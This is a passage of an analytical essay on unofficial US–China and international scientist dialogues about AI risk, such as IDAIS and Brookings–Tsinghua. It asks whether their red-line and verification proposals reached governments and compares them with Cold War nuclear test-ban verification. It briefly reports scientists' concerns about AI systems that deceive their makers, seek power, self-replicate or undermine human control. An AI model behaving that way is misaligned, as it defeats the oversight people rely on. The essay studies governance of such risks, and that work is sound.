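# Unofficial scientist dialogues as a source of AI verification, red-line and emergency proposals

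## What unofficial AI dialogues are and what they have proposed

Unofficial AI dialogues are meetings in which scientists, scholars, company researchers and former officials from rival states discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. Participants usually meet in private for two or three days and often sign a joint statement on what governments and AI developers should do. The best known dialogues bring together Chinese and Western experts, because the United States and China lead the world in AI and their governments have seldom discussed its risks with each other.

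Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. Track II talks involve only non-officials, such as professors, retired ministers, think-tank staff and people from companies. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join the non-officials but attend in a private capacity, so nothing they say commits their governments.

In practice, the line between official and unofficial dialogues is not always clear. The most prominent series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, classifies the early IDAIS meetings as Track 2, or unofficial, in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Yet the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean government agency.

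### Who runs the meetings and what comes out of them

A small non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, runs IDAIS. The Forum began within FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, where Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked on the first meeting before co-founding the Forum. According to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum became independent in the second half of 2024. It finds a partner for each meeting, often a research institute or laboratory in the host country. Foundations cover at least some of the cost. The Packard Foundation's grant record *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

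The joint statement is the part of a dialogue that outsiders see. It runs from a few paragraphs to a few pages, in English and Chinese. Drafters tend to use general language because signatories such as a Tsinghua dean and a Berkeley professor must all accept every line.

Private briefings are much less well documented. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and a Nobel Prize, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. He also met a vice minister of science and technology. AI safety was on the agenda at both meetings, but the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI noted in its newsletter, *Special Edition*, that the official readouts do not reveal which risks came up. This makes the influence of such conversations hard to trace.

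Some participants also want the dialogues to produce shared definitions. Without them, two governments could sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, points out that when China's president, Xi Jinping, calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users, or protecting domestic technology and national security.

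Researchers around the dialogues have also written papers on what the dialogues should discuss. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, by Siddiqui and colleagues, proposes a division of labour. Governments would handle matters close to national security, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping them from non-state groups. Companies and standards bodies would work on reliability and on how to label the origin of content. Track II, or unofficial, dialogues would discuss emerging or novel approaches to safety and governance. On that view, unofficial meetings are the right place for ideas that are not yet ready, which is relevant to how harshly their proposals should be judged for being early.

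### Compute, training runs, red lines and verification

Nearly all the proposals use the same few technical ideas. A training run is the process that produces an AI model, often over weeks or months on many chips. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Compute appeals to people who design agreements because it depends on chips, buildings and electricity, which are easier to find and count than ideas or code.

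A red line is a behaviour, capability or use of AI that the parties agree must never occur. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, without relying on its word.

AI makes that last task difficult. Suppose two governments each promise not to train any model with more than a certain amount of compute. An inspector from one visits the other's data centre. She can see that the chips are running, but she can't tell whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. She also doesn't know whether part of the training run is happening in an undeclared building. She could learn more by examining the software, but it contains commercial and perhaps military secrets, so the host has a legitimate reason to refuse even if it is keeping its promise.

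The United States and China have already had trouble with a promise like this. In 2015 they pledged not to conduct or support cyber-theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

### The five meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both Turing Award winners; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua. They held the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, in partnership with the Ditchley Foundation, FAR.AI and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

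Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints in full. It came out on 31 October, just before the first intergovernmental AI Safety Summit, and mostly called for coordinated global action against "unacceptable risks to humanity". Its recommendations included mandatory registration of the most capable models. Its one numerical recommendation was that leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety.

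The group met again in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as co-host. Hinton joined, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and senior figures from the Chinese AI companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance. Their statement set red lines against developing AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's announcement of the meeting, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' own account, and it does not name the officials or mention any commitments.

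Red lines are of little use without enforcement, which was the subject of a meeting the Safe AI Forum held in Venice in early September 2024 with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The scientists presented their text to policy experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed it. The Venice statement described AI safety as a "global public good" and asked for emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and research into verification. The research was needed because, as FAR.AI wrote in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, researchers still had to develop the techniques that would let states check safety claims by developers and by each other.

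The statement from the fourth meeting, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, was sharper in tone than earlier ones, which had placed the gravest risks largely in the future. The signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine human control, meaning that these systems are able to do so and tend to when they have the chance. They called for red lines that outsiders could verify, safety assurance from developers, and research into systems that are safe by design. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners, and the signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed, said that much of the content echoed the previous statements.

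The next meeting was in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) places it at the Royal Society, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that all four founders signed. This time the main subject was misuse of AI by people, especially non-state groups that could soon gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. The escape of AI from human control moved to the closing warning.

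### Other channels

IDAIS attracts attention because of its laureates, but it is one of many unofficial AI dialogues. Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel.

Some dialogues publish nothing. During the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. It met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Scientists can also write a long public document about research priorities, which are easier to agree on than what a government must give up, and leave diplomacy mostly aside. One example is Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which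 both Chinese and Western researchers contributed. Its chapters cover how to assess risk, including the risk of losing control, and how to build and verify trustworthy systems.

The twelve dialogues share some participants. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin initiative, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements of IDAIS. So did Xue Lan, who heads one of the two Tsinghua centres behind the Shanghai workshop. Carnegie's president signed the Venice statement. When the same proposal appears in several dialogues, several groups may have reached it independently, or the same small group of people may have brought it to each one.

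### The official talks

For most of this period, the governments themselves said little to each other about AI safety. American officials under President Joe Biden pushed to put the subject on the leaders' agenda, and one of them recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave them "essentially a cold shoulder", partly out of anger at US limits on chip exports. The two sides did meet in Geneva in May 2024, but the meeting went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

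One agreement followed later that year, on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for two years, which Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls a freeze. Donald Trump's administration began by dismissing AI safety altogether.

Talks resumed in 2026. When Trump visited China in May, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two teams discussed AI again in September, at a meeting Bessent praised without reservation (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for warning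 of serious incidents. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear what sort of incident would count (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to include sharing methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) include no way for either country to check the other.

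### Two opposing claims

Participants in the unofficial meetings tend to see them as places where experts can work out ideas until governments are ready to use them. Ya-Qin Zhang said after Venice that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements as a reference in writing policy. However, he is one of the founders of IDAIS, and he did not name a policy. ITU also says that Track 2 statements informed later official negotiations. If they are right, the dialogues did something that governments could not easily do for themselves during the two years of silence.

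Sceptics reply that the ideas are too vague to adopt, or that they come too early. When the Venice statement appeared, a writer at Futurism found it "relatively vague on what these exact risks are". Former negotiators worry instead that even a clear proposal may fail. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from the Track II and AI safety world to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample is small, drawn from Kimmel's professional circle, and includes no Chinese officials. Still, it is worrying that people who have had to negotiate with Beijing were less hopeful than those who draft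 the proposals.

According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing university's centre for international security, IDAIS and other Track II meetings have already covered many of the technical issues, and the main obstacle is now political. A usable proposal might therefore go unadopted for political reasons, so non-adoption alone cannot show that it was vague or premature.

Judging between these claims requires checking whether each proposal is specific, whether the technology for it exists, whether governments took it up, and whether they did so because of the dialogue. The last is the hardest to establish. In 2023 the scientists at Ditchley Park asked governments to track AI incidents, and in 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting them. But three years of real incidents and much stronger models might have led the two governments to the same idea without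 the dialogue.

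## How an idea passes from an unofficial meeting to a government

Researchers call the movement of an idea or a person from an unofficial dialogue into official policy "transfer". The psychologist Ronald Fisher gave an influential definition in 2005 that covers both changes of attitude and concrete products such as a framework for negotiation. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) states that an observer tracing a case has to know what moved, who the target was and how it got there. The route is usually the hardest to find out, partly because the people involved have reasons to hide it.

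### Why officials leave some ideas to others

Suppose an American official wants to know whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres if the United States did the same. Asking directly would reveal that Washington is thinking of opening its own data centres, and Chinese negotiators could treat that as a concession already made and bargain from there. They might also take the question as a sign of weakness. Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy* includes a classic definition of the term, which refers to the need for leaders to seem "strong, wary, and indomitable in the face of the enemy".

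The official also has opponents at home. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), written for the US research organisation RAND, Dalia Dassa Kaye studied unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia. She found that cooperative ideas are most dangerous for governments with weak legitimacy, because opposition groups use such ideas against them, especially ideas that look Western.

A more ordinary reason governments take up ideas from unofficial meetings is that officials lack time. R. David Edelman, a former US official who now takes part in Track II talks on AI, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government cannot hold 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies on every question, and that they hope outside experts will do it for them.

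### How the idea travels

An outsider can ask an awkward question with less risk than an official can. Sometimes officials arrange this themselves. One person interviewed for Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* described officials suggesting that participants "float" an idea to see how the other side reacts. If the reaction is good, diplomats raise the idea in the official talks; otherwise, the government can say that a professor was speaking for himself. Such trial balloons depend on what Edelman calls "total deniability".

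Participants come up with many other ideas themselves, without any official asking for them. Listeners from the other side often can't tell whether an official requested an idea. This uncertainty protects the speaker's government, but it also makes the idea an unreliable guide to that government's views.

The reactions then have to reach each side's government. Organisers told Founders Pledge, a philanthropic adviser that has directed money to several of these dialogues, that each side expects the other's participants to brief their own officials, even when no official attended. A participant in US–China talks on AI and biological risk assumed that someone in the room was collecting information on the Americans. He didn't mind, because a report through intelligence channels would arrive faster. Such reports can cover who came, who deferred to whom, and what people said at dinner after reading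 out prepared statements all day. Even a dialogue with good ideas is therefore of little use as a channel if its participants have no officials to brief.

If officials like an idea, they usually reword it. Kaye describes Indian policymakers who attended Track II workshops and then repackaged foreigners' proposals as an Indian initiative. The initiative called for an organisation to monitor confidence-building measures between India and Pakistan, such as giving notice of military exercises so that the other side doesn't mistake them for an attack. The rewording made the idea easier to adopt, but it also removed much of the evidence of where the idea came from.

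People also carry ideas into government. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist, ran private meetings between Israelis and Palestinians before the Oslo Accords. Peter Jones, a scholar of Track II diplomacy, draws on Kelman's work to argue that a dialogue can train future negotiators, supply specific proposals, or help create a political climate in which negotiation is possible. One Pakistani general took part in several dialogues, wrote a book in favour of cooperative security, and then became ambassador to the United States.

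### What the case studies found

Ideas from unofficial meetings often stop spreading before they change government policy. Kaye divides the process into three stages. A small elite learns to think differently (socialization), the ideas spread to parliaments, the press and the public (filtering), and finally policy changes. In the Middle East during the 1990s, about 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, took part in roughly 100 events. Many learned a common vocabulary of arms control, but the ideas hardly spread beyond them, and some participants left with a worse opinion of their adversaries. The results were better in South Asia, where India and Pakistan officially adopted several measures that unofficial (Track II) groups had discussed first, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests.

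Cuhadar's *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (2009) compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. The initiatives affected the process of the official negotiations more than the outcome. In the one case where ideas were successfully transferred to the outcome, the organisers had passed them on effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. Organisers control only the first of these conditions, which IDAIS can work on by improving its briefings.

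Paffenholz and Hashem drew on 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants to study unofficial dialogues on the wars in Yemen and Syria. They concluded that the transfer of ideas to official talks had mostly failed because there was so little official negotiation to influence. People who reported successes gave few details, and several doubted that anyone could track transfer at all. Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI had a similar problem between 2024 and 2026, when there were no official AI talks for them to influence.

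The record of scientists in nuclear arms control is more encouraging. Much of it concerns the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose work Founders Pledge draws on, traced how ideas from these meetings reached Soviet leaders. Moderates in Moscow relied on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the military balance, because their own government kept those figures secret. Evangelista also found that a centralised state could be surprisingly open to outside ideas, because once the general secretary supported a proposal, he could overrule the institutions that opposed it.

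Like the Soviet Union, China has a Politburo and a powerful general secretary, so organisers of AI dialogues can hope that an interested leader would take up their ideas. Founders Pledge calls the comparison a major uncertainty. The same structure would also let one uninterested leader block an idea.

Another political scientist, Emanuel Adler, argued in 1992 that the idea of nuclear arms control had spread through experts. American scientists and strategists developed it in universities and think tanks, the Kennedy administration adopted it, and Soviet experts gradually absorbed it, partly through Pugwash. In Adler's account, politicians chose among the experts' ideas for political reasons, so a good proposal might have to wait for a government that wanted it.

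### The sealed seismic stations and the number of inspections

Informal signalling both succeeded and failed during the 1962–63 negotiations for a nuclear test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban since 1958. Explosions in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect from abroad, but a small underground test causes tremors much like an earthquake's. The US government wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies.

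At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed a way round this. Technicians would place seismometers in sealed boxes at agreed sites inside each country. The instruments would record tremors without foreign staff, and the host would later return them to an international body, whose experts would check the seals for tampering and read the records. Because the instruments would be closer to the tremors, experts could identify more of them as earthquakes, so fewer would need a visit.

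Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough, according to Founders Pledge. A US government panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner had already recommended the same instruments, unmanned seismic stations, in 1959. But Soviet officials had good reason to distrust an American government proposal, and the Pugwash proposal had Soviet scientists' names on it.

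On 19 December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy accepting three automatic stations on Soviet territory. He also offered two or three on-site inspections a year, believing this was what the Americans wanted. According to his letter, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, on 30 October that two to four would be enough. Wiesner had given a similar impression in a private conversation with the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov.

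Kennedy replied on 28 December that Dean remembered mentioning only a number between eight and ten. Kennedy considered even this a large concession, since the United States had previously asked for between twelve and twenty. Two or three was merely an old Soviet offer that Khrushchev had revived. Wiesner said he had been suggesting a way to restart the bargaining, in which Moscow would name a low figure, Washington would lower its own, and the two would settle on a number in between.

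Each leader thought he had made a concession and was waiting for the other to match it. The Americans came down to seven inspections early in 1963, but the Soviets would not go above three. In April Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor acting as a go-between, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and the Americans had then made him look foolish. That August the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, so it needed neither inspectors nor sealed boxes. When scientists returned to seismic monitoring in 1986, they installed the instruments themselves.

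Dean and Wiesner were officials, but they talked much as Track II participants do, informally and without making a binding offer. This let them explore a compromise, but it also left no agreed text to show who had said what. The sealed-box proposal avoided this problem because the scientists had written it down.

Deniable conversations may therefore work better for discussing designs than numbers. Both sides can examine a design on paper, but a hint about a possible compromise on a number can sound like an offer. A scientist who says over dinner that his government could accept a certain limit on training compute runs the same risk as Wiesner.

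### Four questions to ask of a proposal

The sealed boxes succeeded in some respects and failed in others, so a proposal needs a separate answer to each of the four questions:

- **Is it specific?** Two officials who distrust each other should be able to agree on whether a particular act would break it.
- **Is it technically ready?** The instruments or tests it needs should exist and work. For a simple promise, the question is whether anyone could check that the other side is keeping it.
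- **Did governments take it up?** This requires an official text or action. Polite interest at a briefing doesn't count.
- **Did the dialogue cause that?** Resemblance alone doesn't show it.

The sealed boxes were specific and at least close to technically ready. Khrushchev accepted them in principle, and the final treaty did without them.

Showing that a dialogue influenced a government takes several kinds of evidence. A statement that appears after a government has acted can't have prompted the action, although private briefings may have come earlier. Shared wording is useful evidence only when the words are unusual. A phrase as common as "human control" is weak evidence of a link, but an identical definition or the same odd number in both texts would be hard to put down to chance.

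Testimony matters most when it comes from the officials who received the idea, because organisers and funders gain from taking credit. Founders Pledge admits that self-promotion makes some historical claims hard to evaluate. Claims of credit should also be checked against earlier official sources, such as the Berkner panel. If an official source had the idea first, the dialogue did not invent it, but may still have made it acceptable to the other side.

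Even a participant's vivid story may be weak evidence that a meeting influenced policy. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s. In Prague in 1967, a Czech participant surprised him by saying that Moscow feared a rapprochement between the United States and China, which Kissinger later helped to bring about. Founders Pledge doubts that Pugwash was decisive, since the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing might have suggested the same policy to any national security adviser.

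### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best candidate for an AI idea that passed from unofficial meetings to governments is the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that their statement was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement.

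The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua CISS had been running a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Participants described it in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, thought these memos were among the most useful things they did. The memos made it harder for each country to believe that the other didn't understand the dangers, a belief that would give both a reason to neglect safety and rush their own systems into use.

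The two teams also played war games about accidents with military AI. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell whether China or the United States was responsible. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop.

By April 2024 the dialogue had reached a common understanding, reported in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed much the same principle seven months later. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said he was proud of this but did not say that the dialogue had caused it. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, saying that five years of Track II discussions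 laid the groundwork for the leaders' decision.

However, the American government had the idea first. The United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, during a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Kahl was then a senior Pentagon official, so he may have brought the position from the government into the dialogue. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment.

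China had also shown signs of interest before the dialogue published its text. In November 2023, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) described China as receptive to renouncing AI in nuclear command and control. But the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 produced no such agreement, and in July The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) found no sign that the two positions were converging.

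By November the leaders had reached an agreement, and accounts of why differ. Concordia AI credits the official talks, although they had failed to produce an agreement at the time. Camp and Bachman describe it as the Biden administration's last effort to make progress before leaving office. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, credits a glossary of AI terms that the dialogue's two teams had published in August. The glossary did come out before the leaders' decision, but nothing else links the two.

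The 2022 commitment covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, including, for example, the warning systems used to tell a president whether missiles are on their way. The Lima statement covered only the decision itself, as the dialogue's text did. The leaders may have borrowed the narrower wording from the dialogue, but the similarity is weak evidence of this. It is at least as likely that both texts are narrow because China would accept nothing broader.

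The dialogue therefore seems not to have originated the principle. It could have done what Pugwash did for the seismic stations, by giving Chinese officials a version that Chinese experts had helped to write. Testimony from a Chinese official would settle the matter, but the people claiming credit are the dialogue's own organisers and funders. The statement itself is clear in principle but doesn't define "control", and neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

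### From nuclear weapons to other military decisions

The agreement that Scott Bessent announced in November 2026 extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons. In an interview carried by AsiaOne, he described it in two ways: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

These are quite different promises. The first version would seem to forbid, for example, a ship's defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile, while the second would allow it. Until the governments settle on a text, the agreement is too vague for either to accuse the other of breaking it.

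The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed by April 2024 that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. But an official US-led declaration on military AI had already given priority to human oversight in 2023. Camp and Bachman count 55 countries that endorsed it, but China declined to sign. The new part in 2026 is therefore China's agreement, which a dialogue might have influenced.

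The evidence that the dialogue influenced Trump and Xi is thin. According to Concordia AI, in May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS, the dialogue's Chinese host, proposed building on the Lima statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and by working out more detailed ways to assess and control the risks of AI in nuclear systems. Trump and Xi instead applied a short principle to a much wider range of military action, so if they were following advice from the dialogue, it was not Sun's public advice.

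### The digital-economy agreement of October 2025

A less famous dialogue allows a better test, because it produced a list of requests shortly before official talks resumed. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund brought together former officials, scholars and people from industry in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. Their consensus agreement, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), recommended government talks on AI safety and security, focused on making the two countries' AI testing methods compatible. It also asked both governments to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, and proposed a separate dialogue among leading laboratories and safety experts on losing control of AI.

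Some of this happened, since Bessent expected the official dialogue set up in May 2026 to cover testing methods. But the suggestion to restart the 2024 talks was hardly original. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also made it at Davos in January 2026.

The promise not to attack data centres is more distinctive. If both governments had adopted it, that would be fairly strong evidence that the dialogue had influenced them. Bessent didn't mention it in his account of the November agreement. He spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. So the parts of the consensus agreement that match later policy are the parts that many people were already proposing, and the match is weak evidence that governments got those ideas from the dialogue.

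The document may still have helped in a less visible way. It notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the two countries can easily misunderstand each other when they discuss "AI safety". Officials preparing for talks need to know this, but if they learned it from a briefing by someone who had been in Beijing, no public record would show it.

### Did the London meeting lead or follow?

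The declaration from the IDAIS meeting in London on 17–19 April 2026 warned that within a year non-state groups, even those with minimal technical skill, would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities, and that biological misuse was not far behind. Tsinghua IIIS lists the declaration's priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on the most advanced models, and improving the ability to evaluate them. The cyberattack warning is specific enough for events to prove it wrong, but the priorities are broader and leave governments to decide how strong a safeguard must be.

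Bessent gave the official dialogue much the same aim after Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May, about four weeks after the scientists had drafted their statement. Tsinghua IIIS did not publish its account of the declaration until 3 June, so any influence on the summit probably came through earlier publicity or private briefings.

But the concern predated both events. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas where misuse of AI was especially worrying. Brookings had suggested in April 2024 that the two governments discuss AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and the use of AI to develop dangerous pathogens.

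New models had also made the danger more pressing for everyone. The day Trump's visit began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of rapidly advancing capabilities. The London meeting came slightly before the official announcement, but the scientists there and the governments in Washington and Beijing were probably responding to the same events, possibly including the same new models. Nobody has produced a briefing note or an official's recollection that connects the meeting to the announcement.

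## When unofficial scientists built and tested verification themselves

Unofficial dialogues usually produce documents, but in the late 1980s the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences took instruments to sites near a nuclear test site and later to a warship carrying a nuclear missile. They hoped to show that the two countries could check each other's weapons. The US government often argued against new limits by saying that compliance was hard to check, so a successful measurement would weaken its case.

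### Seismometers around the Soviet test site

The 1963 test ban left underground explosions legal. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited them to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had still not ratified it in August 1985, when the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. President Ronald Reagan refused. He doubted that anyone could verify a complete ban and thought the United States needed tests to keep its weapons effective.

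Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, was trying to work out how many tests the United States had kept secret. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalled realising that seismometers outside the Nevada Test Site could pick up small explosions there. He expected nobody to fund a project that exposed only American tests, so a colleague suggested putting instruments in the Soviet Union too. In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev asking for permission, and showed them to a diplomat at the Soviet embassy. The plan ended when the diplomat insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to stop testing.

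Cochran had more luck with scientists. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, knew Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy who advised Gorbachev. The two men organised a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, where Cochran presented his idea. Velikhov got the Soviet government's approval within a week, and on 28 May Velikhov and NRDC's chairman signed an agreement to put three seismic stations near each country's main test site.

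The Soviet leadership may already have wanted foreign seismic monitoring. According to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), Velikhov told von Hippel in October 1985 that the Soviet Union would let foreigners set up seismometers around its test site in Kazakhstan. If so, NRDC did not have to persuade the leadership of the principle. It supplied a plan, a team and about $1 million, which it raised in three weeks.

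Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987) reported in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that seismologists from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July 1986. On the same day, the Communist Party's leadership formally endorsed the project. The CPSU Central Committee's resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and ordered an interview with him in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. The Soviet government clearly saw the project as good publicity, although some members of the Politburo had strongly opposed letting the Americans in.

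### What the stations could detect

By the end of August there were three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site, so the Americans could monitor the site without entering it. According to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), the teams began with portable seismometers on the surface. They then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where there is less surface noise, and lowered in instruments that could record high-frequency waves.

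High frequencies mattered because a country could cheat by setting off a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity, which muffles it. Charles Archambeau, the seismologist who led the project's research, had calculated with two colleagues that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on all but small tests even if the Soviets muffled their tests this way. The calculation assumed that the Soviet Union had quiet enough sites and that high-frequency waves travelled well through its old, stable rock. Three stations could not monitor a whole country, but they could test those assumptions, and the early data supported them. In 1987 the scientists demonstrated the stations' sensitivity by setting off chemical explosions near the test site, with yields of 20 tons and 10 tons, the latter one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty's limit.

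The stations could also help to settle an argument over whether the Soviet Union had broken that limit. Seismologists estimate the size of a distant explosion with a formula that van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give as

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction

where A and B come from past explosions of known size. The correction is necessary because hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the cooler rock under Kazakhstan lets them through. A Soviet explosion therefore looks bigger from abroad than an American one of the same size. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, even a modest error in the correction multiplies the estimate. When seismologists applied the Nevada formula without a correction to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons.

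In 1977 a US Air Force review panel chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Partly as a result, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s. The Kazakh stations could be used to measure the correction directly by recording American explosions in Nevada, whose yields the US government knew. This would work because a wave loses the same strength whichever way it travels between two places. Cochran reported that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

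### Two reluctant hosts

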